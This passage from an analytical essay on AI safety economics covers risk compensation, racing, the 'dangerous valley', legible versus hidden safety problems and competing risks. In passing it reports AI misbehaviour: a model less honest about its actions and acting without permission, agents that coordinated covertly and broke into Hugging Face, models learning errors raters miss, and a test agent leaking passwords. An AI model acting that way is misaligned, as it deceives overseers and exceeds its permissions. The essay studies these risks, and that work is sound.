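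Trammell's calculations also assume that the developer knows the true risk. If it instead believes safety work is twice as effective as it is, it will choose C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, it picks C = 3 instead of 1, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. Doubling S to 4 lowers survival further, to 0.17. The mistake makes the situation much more dangerous, but extra safety work still lowers survival, as it did without the mistake. Compensation becomes stronger if the developer overestimates what *additional* safety work achieves.

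Some research corrects these beliefs instead of making a system safer. For example, tests for dangerous capabilities can show a developer that a planned release is riskier than it thought. Such tests don't make greater capability less risky, so Trammell expects them to avoid this form of risk compensation. The commenter who doubted that developers would show restraint adds that much technical safety research also helps people agree on how large the risks are. That matters when there are several developers, because the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to go ahead first.

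Trammell also suggests concentrating safety research on systems that developers will deploy anyway. If research makes a moderately capable system much safer but does little for a far more powerful one, the developer has less reason to deploy the more powerful one. The drawback is that the most powerful systems may need safety research most.

### How rivals change the calculation

Competition can give developers another reason to trade a safety gain for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and others in which companies trade safety against performance. In the model, when a breakthrough makes every system safer at a given level of performance, companies accept riskier systems to get ahead of one another, which can erase the whole benefit.

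As in Trammell's model, this stops once companies reach a level of performance they can't afford to exceed. Companies that care little about safety may already have reached it, so a safety breakthrough helps most with the least careful developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that, under many assumptions, it is better to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one will cut fewer corners to keep up.

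The two models differ on how often safety work increases total risk. Trammell expects developers to take on enough extra risk to more than offset the safety gain whenever they prefer life without AI to a catastrophe and are holding back a great deal. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice, partly because it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Trammell's formula assumes such an improvement. One of the main open questions is therefore whether real safety techniques keep working as systems become more capable. A technique that stops working early may backfire less, provided developers know where it stops working.

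Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, apply similar reasoning to states racing to deploy a risky technology. A state that is far behind usually waits, but one that is only slightly behind a bitter enemy may cut corners. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues find that small safety improvements can increase the total risk, while larger ones reduce it. Enmity never makes the race itself safer, but a smaller improvement is enough to reduce the risk between bitter enemies. They are already more willing to deploy dangerous versions, so a safety improvement has less restraint to undo.

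Some experimental evidence supports the idea that losing ground encourages recklessness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices sped up their progress but added to a risk that they bore themselves. The experiment therefore provides weaker evidence about catastrophes that mostly harm other people, where the temptation to cut corners should be greater.

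Developers have less reason to race when a small lead may not bring victory. In the model that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager summarise in *Information in risky technology races*, developers who know they are nearly level still avoid a dangerous race if luck plays a moderately large part in who wins, because accepting more risk of disaster would improve their chances too little to be worthwhile. This may help explain why leading AI companies published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to the predictions of an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which the more capable developer always won.

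In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three developers. Each spends half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. These inputs are illustrative, and most of the main ones come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

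If every developer has to spend 25% on safety, the risk falls to 53.6%. Gan's parameters imply that it would have fallen to about 46% at the original research share, but the developers speed up, which removes part of the benefit and gives an offset ratio of roughly 0.26. A common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff, lengthens the 18 months to 69 and reduces the risk much further, to 4.1%, mainly because safety researchers have more time before each dangerous step.

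Gan finds that each developer races harder as the number of developers grows. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a similar result from a separate model, in which firms shift resources from safety to speed. Both results depend on the assumption that arriving first is very valuable.

A limit on speed works like the ceiling on C in Trammell's model. Trammell also suggests combining safety work with a cap on capability. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but sets no such limit. Gan concludes that the audits could reduce risk by increasing safety effort, but that the accord would not slow the race, since each developer would still gain as much from speeding up.

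### The dangerous valley

A developer may also release a system that is safe enough for its own purposes but too dangerous for everyone else. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the dangerous valley in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. Even a selfish developer will hold back a very unsafe system because it fears the consequences, and a very safe system does little harm when released. At intermediate levels of safety, the developer profits from a release that society would reject, because other people bear most of the risk.

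Suppose a developer would gain 10 units from releasing a system and lose 50 in a catastrophe. It releases the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. Society would gain 20 units and lose 500, so it benefits only if the chance is below 4%. If alignment research lowers the chance from 30% to 10%, the developer releases the system and society has an expected net loss of 30 units. If the research lowers the chance to 2% instead, society has an expected net gain of 10 units.

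The valley doesn't appear if the developer's ratio of gains to losses matches society's, since both would then approve the same releases. In Trammell's model, by contrast, survival can fall even if everyone agrees the extra capability is worth the risk. The valley can also appear before release, because a sufficiently capable system may be dangerous during training.

Guest and colleagues suggest ways to narrow the gap between private and public interests. Governments could require licences and refuse them for systems that would pose more risk than society accepts. Developers could agree to share profits above some very high threshold, which would reduce the reward for taking large risks. Better security for model weights would reduce the number of people who could release a system recklessly. In the example, a licensing rule that blocked releases above a 4% risk would remove the valley if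 the regulator could estimate the risk accurately. But regulators can be mistaken or face pressure to approve a system, so the valley may reappear in their decisions. Guest and colleagues still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if institutions take precautions like these.

### Did feedback training speed up AI?

Feedback training is the most likely example of a safety technique that encouraged riskier behaviour. Trammell suggests it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have. Some critics make a different claim, that it made AI more profitable and so attracted money for building stronger systems. That could have happened even if no company considered safety when deciding what to release.

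The evidence about release decisions is mixed. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. A tester who used the version between those stages reported that it tried to satisfy any request, however terrible, and once suggested assassinating named leaders in AI. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release that version, so the second round of training probably helped make GPT-4's public release possible, as risk compensation theory would predict.

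Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, is some evidence against the idea that better safety techniques encourage riskier deployment. According to Guest and colleagues, Microsoft could apparently have used feedback training to make the chatbot less blatantly misaligned, but released it without doing so. A company willing to do that was showing little restraint, so better safety techniques would have had less effect on its decision to release.

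The argument about money mostly concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on feedback training between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI involve human judgement, so researchers needed to learn how to train models with it. He considered feedback training most useful as a foundation for better methods, and didn't claim that all research on it is beneficial.

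As for speeding up AI, Christiano thought feedback training mattered little to companies' revenue at the time. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and developers had other quick fixes for obvious problems. Safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to make models more capable, so any progress they caused by accident was probably a small part of the total.

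One critic replied that this was a strange thing to say just after the success of ChatGPT, which differed from the earlier GPT-3 almost only in its feedback training. The critic thought feedback training was responsible for most of that success, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Guest and colleagues note that Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared.

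Others in the discussion of Christiano's essay doubted that feedback training deserved so much credit. It improved only modestly on supervised fine-tuning, and ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use than OpenAI's earlier models. One participant expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have developed feedback training or something equally good without the earlier safety research.

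If that is right, the research did little to speed up AI, but it also deserves little credit for making ChatGPT safer. Its main benefit would have to be what safety researchers learned early and used later. If the research instead brought ChatGPT forward by a year, it left a year less to prepare for more powerful systems. Part of the $10 billion would then be investment that arrived early, since another chatbot might eventually have started the same race.

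OpenAI's internal records could narrow the disagreement. Comparing user demand for otherwise similar models with and without feedback training would show how much the training contributed to ChatGPT's appeal. Pre-launch reviews would show whether OpenAI had held back a model over safety concerns and then released it because feedback training had resolved them.

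## Whether solving the recognised problems first can backfire

Some researchers' objections extend far beyond feedback training. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving almost any well-known safety problem can raise the total risk if that problem was keeping developers from deploying a dangerous system. Dai's developer deploys because it can't see the remaining dangers, whereas the developer in Trammell's model knows the risk and accepts more of it in exchange for capability.

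### Dai's argument

Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it. Other problems stay hidden from them because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Legibility is a matter of degree, but two categories are enough for the argument:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a problem they recognise appears unsolved.
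2. They may well deploy it while hidden problems remain unsolved.
3. Solving a recognised problem can therefore bring deployment forward.
4. Researchers then have less time to solve the hidden problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely, much like work that makes AI more capable.

Most AI companies would hold back a model that said it wanted to exterminate humanity or that helped terrorists build biological weapons. Hidden problems are harder to illustrate, because people who can't see a problem tend to dismiss examples of it. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists some candidates. One is that the power AI gives people may corrupt their values. Another is that advanced AI may make catastrophic philosophical mistakes unless it is good at philosophy.

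If leaders delay deployment until the problems they can see are solved, then showing them a hidden problem is almost as good as solving it. Dai ranks revealing hidden problems above trying to solve them directly, since developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. If so, a research project can also turn from helpful to harmful, because once leaders recognise the problem, further progress on it brings deployment closer. Dai therefore advises researchers to move on to a problem that is still hidden.

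### What two years can cost

Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving a hidden problem. If companies deploy after six years, the chance that it is still unsolved is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If solving a recognised problem early leads them to deploy after four years instead, the chance is 0.9⁴, or 66%, which is about 12.5 percentage points higher.

If leaders were certain to wait, they would have deployed only after someone had solved the recognised problem anyway. The early solution then prevents no harm and only costs time. But suppose there is only a probability w that they would have waited until year 6, and that otherwise they would have deployed in year 4 with the recognised problem unsolved. The early solution now prevents harm in the cases where they wouldn't have waited. If the hidden problem does h times as much harm as the recognised one when left unsolved, then

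offset ratio = 0.125 × h × w/(1 − w).

| Chance that leaders would have waited | Offset ratio if both problems are equally harmful | Offset ratio if the hidden problem is five times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 5.6 |

With equally harmful problems, the early solution does net harm only if the chance that leaders would have waited is above about 89%.

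How much risk losing two years adds also depends on which years they are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning powerful ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If the annual chance of solving the hidden problem is 10% for four years and 30% for the next two, the chance that it is still unsolved after year 6 is 32%. Deploying in year 4 instead of year 6 then raises the chance that the problem is unsolved at deployment by 33 percentage points, compared with 12.5 if the annual chance stays at 10%.

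### Would leaders really wait?

Many commenters on Dai's essay doubted that leaders wait for recognised problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's AI chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third noted that software companies have rushed releases ever since they stopped shipping programs on discs, because they can now fix bugs after users find them.

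Dai answered that the argument then applies to whichever problems do delay deployment. This preserves the logic but narrows its scope, because anyone who uses it against a research project has to show that the project's problem is one of them. A commenter's example, the quality of Claude's constitution, probably isn't. Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model because that document was poor, so if nobody improved it, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and behave worse, which could be fatal even though the problem is recognised.

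The same doubt weakens the case for publicising hidden problems, which postpones deployment only if leaders act on what they learn. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* had lost faith that this would happen, and expected markets and governments to select only the alignment work that suits them. But publicity can also attract researchers. If it raised the annual chance of a solution from 10% to 30%, the chance that the problem was still unsolved after four years would fall from 66% to 24%, even if no company delayed deployment.

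Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI, however, did not delay its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, despite some testers' doubts.

The clearest examples of waiting come from autumn 2026. On 28 September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without asking permission. Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

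On 30 November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused some launches because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost, but investors evidently didn't see this one as a disaster.

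So leaders do sometimes wait when they can measure a problem, and there is also evidence that they carry on when they can't see one. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down: that attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors. As Dai would predict, companies became more cautious once the problem was visible, although it took an accident to reveal it.

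However, these delays were short. In the example, six extra weeks after year 4 would lower the chance that the hidden problem is still unsolved from 65.6% to 64.8%. A researcher whose solution lets a company avoid such a delay adds less than one percentage point to that chance. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Dai likewise suspects that short pauses help surprisingly little, because AI could go wrong in many separate ways.

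Dai's argument therefore matters most for problems that could delay deployment for years, and no company has shown that it would wait that long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

A delay also helps with hidden problems only if someone spends the time on them. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If they all work on faults the company already knows about, the delay may do little about the hidden ones.

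A fixed waiting period would weaken the link between solving a known problem and moving faster, because solving the problem early wouldn't shorten the wait. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Such a rule also fits Dai's later suggestion that it may be more effective to convince leaders that unseen problems probably exist than to explain the problems one by one.

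### When work on one problem affects the other

Dai reads Christiano as defending feedback training on the grounds that solving a recognised problem may be a step towards solving a hidden one. Dai asks in response whether it would be safer and more valuable to work on even less visible problems.

Another commenter argued that problems often become easier to solve as they become more visible, because researchers can reproduce them in real models and run experiments. Dai assumes that the problems are equally tractable, so the comparison doesn't show which work is better when they aren't. A researcher who could make ten times as much progress on a recognised problem might reasonably choose it despite some effect on timing.

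Work on recognised problems can also make hidden ones worse, as when feedback training teaches a model to make errors that raters miss. One commenter worried about this more than about earlier deployment. Research on a recognised problem brings deployment forward only if it solves the problem or appears to. Sometimes it delays deployment by showing that the problem is harder than leaders thought. For example, if attackers keep defeating every published defence against misuse, regulators have a reason to be more cautious.

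### The climber who is certain to fall

Dai's argument doesn't apply to a lot of safety work. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present an argument against any measure that lets AI become more powerful before it fails. They offer it as a puzzle because its premises look reasonable but its conclusion doesn't.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. The AI version runs as follows:

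1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (In a footnote, they define failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make matters worse.

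It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One, from optimists, is that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, while causing damage requires hardly any. They also argue that using AI to protect people from AI wouldn't solve the problem, since a catastrophe could happen during a brief period when AI's destructive abilities were ahead of its protective ones.

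Mitigation means reducing the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this faces the same obstacles and can backfire by making the date of failure less predictable. Suppose harm grows with the square of the year in which AI fails, so that a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm. If failure is instead equally likely in year 1 and year 9, the average date is still year 5, but the expected harm is 41 units. Cappelen and colleagues concede that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock, both prevent a fall and soften it, and could be worthwhile even if the climber gets higher.

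Holists object to judging everything by the first failure. Some argue that people would learn more from a worse failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. Other holists argue that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble because the benefits are very uncertain.

In the last holist reply, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. If we can save only the village, we obviously should, even though this makes the first attack larger. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in the terrorist's case. With AI, they say, we can't be sure that the later disasters will happen whatever we do, since a superintelligent AI might ignore us. Preventing the early accidents might also attract investment and bring the final disaster forward.

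Their answer is hard to reconcile with their own premise that failure is certain. An accident that kills 10,000 people is more likely than the end of humanity, but it isn't certain either, and the argument depends heavily on certainty. Suppose that without a safety measure AI will definitely fail and do 10 units of harm, while with the measure any failure will do 50. If failure remains certain, the measure makes the harm five times greater. If the measure reduces the chance of failure to 10%, the expected harm falls to 5 units. The measure is worth having if it reduces the chance of failure below 20%.

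Whether failure is certain depends on how the annual risk changes. If it stays at 10%, failure will eventually happen. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of failure ever happening is only about 19%. Human fallibility may well prevent the annual risk from falling to zero, as Cappelen and colleagues argue. But at 0.1% a year, the average wait for a failure would be 1,000 years, and centuries of benefits would matter a great deal when weighed against the eventual failure.

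The premise that later failures are worse has better support. Amodei notes that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, but fears that within 6 to 12 months equally misaligned agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack was far too small to count as a failure by the philosophers' definition, yet it led companies to slow down. People can evidently learn from small accidents without withholding safety measures to let a bigger one happen.

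### Telling a sound case from a reflex

One commenter distrusted arguments like Dai's, which oppose a straightforward improvement because other people would respond badly to it. Dai replied that the case against making AI more capable takes the same form, since a capable model does harm only if people deploy it too early or fail to secure it.

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) finds this pattern throughout modern politics, in the opposition to the French Revolution, to wider voting rights and to the welfare state. Opponents claimed that a reform would achieve the opposite of its aim (perversity), change nothing important (futility) or endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy). A perverse safety measure has an offset ratio above 1, and a futile one has a ratio of about 1 or never worked at all. Hirschman adds that any group out of power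 may use these arguments, not only conservatives.

Hirschman accepts that perverse effects occur but thinks they are much rarer than people claim. Side effects usually cancel only part of the benefit, as he expects with seat belts. According to most local accounts, a 1936 Colombian land reform led landowners to evict the tenants it was meant to help. Hirschman studied the record and concluded that the critics had been unfair and that the law had done some good. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) likewise finds that claims of perverse effects are sometimes supported by evidence but are often speculation.

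Hirschman expects perverse effects to be uncommon because governments adjust their policies repeatedly and can correct the mistakes they notice. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because a company can learn from one model's release how long to delay the next, but it can't correct a problem nobody has noticed or reverse a catastrophe. Claims of perverse effects are also hard to refute without feedback, which is a reason to ask the people who make them for more evidence.

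The best evidence on Dai's argument would come from companies' launch records, which could show which unsolved problems delayed a release, for how long, and how soon the company released the model after solving them. If a model would have come out on the same date anyway, solving its known problems didn't bring deployment forward. Researchers would also need evidence that somebody was making progress on hidden problems during the delays.

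Dai's argument can be tested because it predicts harm from solving problems that delay releases, but not from improving a document that no company would delay a release to fix. The climber argument is harder to test, because a long period without a disaster could mean either that AI has become safe or that a worse failure is coming. Researchers could look instead at less serious accidents. If the number per million hours of use kept falling with each generation of models, even as the models became more capable, the claim that a major failure is certain would be harder to defend.

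## What remains when one of several dangers is removed

A safety measure can reduce total risk by less than expected, even if nobody reacts to it. A world that escapes one catastrophe still faces the others, and one of them may happen instead. Statisticians call dangers like these, any of which can occur first, competing risks. The remaining dangers are no greater than before, so this is not displacement, although it is easy to mistake for it.

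### Life expectancy without cancer

Demographers deal with competing risks when they calculate how much longer people would live if one cause of death disappeared. They start with a life table, which applies the death rates at each age to an imaginary group of people from birth until all have died. To estimate the effect of eliminating cancer, they set its death rate to zero at every age, keep the other rates the same and recalculate the average lifespan.

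The US National Center for Health Statistics has estimated how much life expectancy would rise if each of 33 causes of death were eliminated. According to its *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), Americans had a 22% chance of dying of cancer, but eliminating it would have added only a little over 3 years, or roughly 4%, to a life expectancy of about 77. Those who would have died of cancer would have lived about 14 years longer on average before dying of something else.

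A cure for cancer would have reduced US deaths by nearly 18% in the first year, according to *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated* (Keyfitz, 1977). The people saved would eventually die of something else, such as heart disease, so the benefit depends on how much longer they live. Cancer mostly strikes at ages when other fatal illnesses are also common. Once the survivors had grown older, the death rate would therefore have settled only about 3% below its original level, by Keyfitz's figures for American men. Keyfitz calls this the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

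### Two dangers of 40% each

Humanity, unlike a person, isn't certain to meet a fatal catastrophe by any particular date. Many worlds saved from one danger would therefore escape the others too, so the correction for the remaining dangers is smaller than it is with cancer.

Suppose an AI takeover and an engineered pandemic each have a 40% chance of destroying the world this century if nothing else destroys it first. Suppose also that they are independent, so knowing whether one would happen doesn't change the probability of the other. Both would then happen in 40% × 40% = 16% of possible futures, and we assume each is equally likely to come first. The table shows what preventing every takeover would do.

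| What would happen | Futures out of 100 | Outcome if takeovers are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36 | Survival |
| Takeover only | 24 | Survival |
| Pandemic only | 24 | Pandemic |
| Both, takeover first | 8 | Pandemic |
| Both, pandemic first | 8 | Pandemic |

The total risk is 64%. Takeovers account for 32 points, 24 from futures with only a takeover and 8 from futures where a takeover comes before a pandemic. Pandemics account for the other 32. Preventing takeovers lowers the total risk by 24 points, to 40%. The other 8 points shift to pandemics, although pandemics are no more likely to strike a surviving world than before.

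If the two dangers have probabilities a and b, then

total risk = a + b − ab

share of the danger with probability a = a − ab/2

gain from removing it = a − ab.

The share exceeds the gain by ab/2, which shrinks quickly as the risks get smaller. With two dangers of 10% each, the total risk is 19% and each danger accounts for 9.5 points. Removing one leaves 10%, so the gain is 9 points, and the remaining danger now accounts for half a point more than before. The share overstates the gain by a third when the dangers are 40% each, but by only about 6% when they are 10% each.

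A danger's share of the total risk also depends on timing, but the gain from removing it does not. If takeovers always came before pandemics, they would account for 40 of the 64 points, yet preventing them would still lower the total by only 24. An early danger can therefore look like a better target than it is.

### Why shares mislead when risks are large

Estimates of an alignment agenda's value usually start from its threat model's share of total risk. In the 40% example, the shares add up to the total risk of 64 points, but the reductions from removing each danger alone add up to only 48. Removing both dangers eliminates all 64. Work on one danger therefore becomes more valuable when somebody else solves the other. Preventing pandemics reduces total risk by 24 points while takeovers remain possible, and by 40 points once they are no longer possible.

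Weighting by shares also favours agendas aimed at the smaller danger. Suppose the probability of a takeover is 60% and that of a pandemic is 20%. If the two are independent, the probability of at least one is 68%.

| Danger | Share of total risk (points) | Gain from removing it alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 54 | 48 |
| Pandemic | 14 | 8 |

Both figures fall by 6 points, which is a ninth of the takeover share but nearly half of the pandemic share. Preventing takeovers is worth six times as much as preventing pandemics, although the takeover share is less than four times the pandemic share.

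For two independent dangers that are equally likely to come first, a share can be converted into a gain:

gain = share × (1 − b)/(1 − b/2),

where b is the probability of the other danger. The same factor applies to an agenda that removes only part of a danger. With two dangers of 40% it is 0.75, so an agenda that prevented a third of takeovers would reduce total risk by 8 points, compared with the 10.7 that its share suggests.

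The correction is small for the contest essay that put the total risk from AGI at 12%, half of it from loss of control. If the two halves are independent, removing a third of the loss-of-control risk would reduce the total by about 1.94 points instead of 2, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the 12% estimate. But the correction could matter a great deal to someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

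Toby Ord's *The Precipice* also weights dangers by their contribution to total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes Ord's recommendation that the world divide its resources in proportion to those contributions when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable. The critique praises Ord's mathematics of how risks combine, but objects that some risks are probably much easier to reduce than others. Ord estimates total existential risk this century at about one in six. At that level, differences in tractability could easily matter more than the correction for competing risks.

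When survival is unlikely, however, the best choice can be the one that adds fewer percentage points to the chance of surviving a catastrophe. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%).

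Elga and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent catastrophes. The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to projects against the catastrophes humanity was least likely to survive. Telling them by what factor each project could multiply the chance of survival didn't improve their choices. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. The participants were members of the public, so policymakers might do better.

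In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when each risk is below 10%. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, raising the 90% slightly is worth only 10% more than raising the 99% by the same amount.

Small risks can still require a large correction if they recur. A danger with a 10% chance of striking each century has a 65% chance of striking at least once in ten centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme. In the most favourable of their models, the programme cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life it saved. They assumed that humanity would last a million years if it avoided a biological catastrophe. Thorstad included a total existential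 risk of 20% per century and got $50 to $200 per year of life, because some other catastrophe would probably end most of the saved futures fairly soon.

That result depends on the risk staying at 20% per century. If it soon fell to a permanently low level, a world that survived the present danger could expect a very long future, and most of the original benefit would return. Thorstad largely sets this possibility aside.

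### When the same worlds face both dangers

Keyfitz's calculation assumes that people saved from cancer are otherwise as healthy as anyone else their age. The people saved are probably more prone to other diseases, so Keyfitz treats the calculated gain as an upper limit. Catastrophes may be correlated in the same way, because a world that handles one danger badly may handle others badly too.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI developers are careless, and that takeovers and pandemics each have a probability of 70% if they are careless and 10% if they are careful. Each danger still has an overall probability of 40%, but both happen in 25% of futures, compared with 16% if the dangers were independent. The chance of at least one is 55%, which is lower than in the independent case. However, preventing takeovers reduces it by only 15 points, because most takeovers happen when developers are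 careless, and a pandemic is then also likely.

The table keeps each danger at 40% and varies how often both would happen.

| Futures in which both would happen | Total risk | Share of each danger (points) | Gain from removing one (points) | Risk that reappears (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 16% (independent) | 64% | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| 25% | 55% | 27.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 40% | 40% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

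At the bottom of the range, the two dangers always occur in the same futures, so removing only one saves nobody. The share equals the gain at the top, where the dangers never occur together. The earlier calculation of takeover and misuse risk is at the top, because in it a single AGI is either misaligned and liable to take over or aligned and open to misuse. If aligning the AGI adds misuse risk, the whole increase is displacement.

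Correlation between dangers makes it more valuable to work on a shared cause. If all developers became careful, the total risk in the example would fall by 36 points, from 55% to 19%, compared with 15 points for preventing takeovers alone. Keyfitz similarly argues that if cancer and heart disease are merely different results of ageing cells, curing either may achieve little, and researchers should work on ageing itself.

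*Competing risks to breast cancer mortality in Catalonia* notes that body weight, smoking and diet affect both breast cancer and heart disease. If deaths from other causes also fell when breast cancer was eliminated, the gain would exceed the life-table estimate. A campaign against smoking might bring this extra benefit, but a screening programme that prevented only breast cancer deaths wouldn't. The equivalent for AI is diffusion of benefits, where a measure against one danger also reduces others. A calculation that holds every other danger constant leaves out this effect.

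### Keeping the correction apart from displacement

When takeovers become impossible, the number of worlds that end in a pandemic rises from 32 to 40, so applying the causal test to that number would wrongly show displacement. The test should be applied to the chance that a pandemic would strike if nothing else destroyed the world first. That chance stays at 40%, so no risk has been displaced.

Unlike a catastrophe, a software test can be rerun. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 100 long tasks and stops each run as soon as the agent wrongly deletes a file or leaks a password. The developer records 32 deletions and 32 leaks, then trains the agent not to delete files. When the developer repeats the test, the agent deletes no files but leaks a password in 45 runs. The training may have made the agent more likely to leak passwords, or the 13 extra leaks could come from runs that a deletion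 would previously have ended.

To find out, the developer can run the old agent again, restore any file it deletes and let it continue. If the agent leaks a password in 40 of the 100 runs, deletions had been hiding 8 of the extra leaks. The training caused the other 5, provided the difference is too large to be chance, and only those 5 are displaced risk.

Comparing the new agent only with old runs that had no deletion would be a mistake. Difficult tasks may provoke both faults, and if so, those old runs involved easier tasks and would make the new agent look worse than it is.

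Failures of either kind fell by 19, from 64 to 45. The developer can calculate this drop by subtracting all 13 extra leaks from the 32 recorded deletions, or by subtracting only the 5 displaced leaks from the 24 runs that would have succeeded if deletions had stopped and nothing else had changed. Subtracting 13 from 24 would count the 8 hidden leaks twice and understate the drop as 11.

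## Estimating an agenda's net effect

A single alignment agenda can hide faults, help malicious operators and bring deployment forward, so anyone deciding whether to fund it has to combine these effects. The arithmetic is easy, but most of the inputs are guesses. The calculation can still show which of two agendas looks better and which unknown would change the choice.

### The calculation

The estimate has five steps:

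1. List the threat models. For each, write down the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nothing else did so first.
2. Enter the agenda's gross reduction in each threat model it targets.
3. For each of those reductions, enter how much it would raise every other risk. These entries make up the displacement table.
4. Add up the unintended benefits and subtract them from the displaced risk.
5. Apply all the changes to the original chances and recalculate the total risk, which corrects for competing risks.

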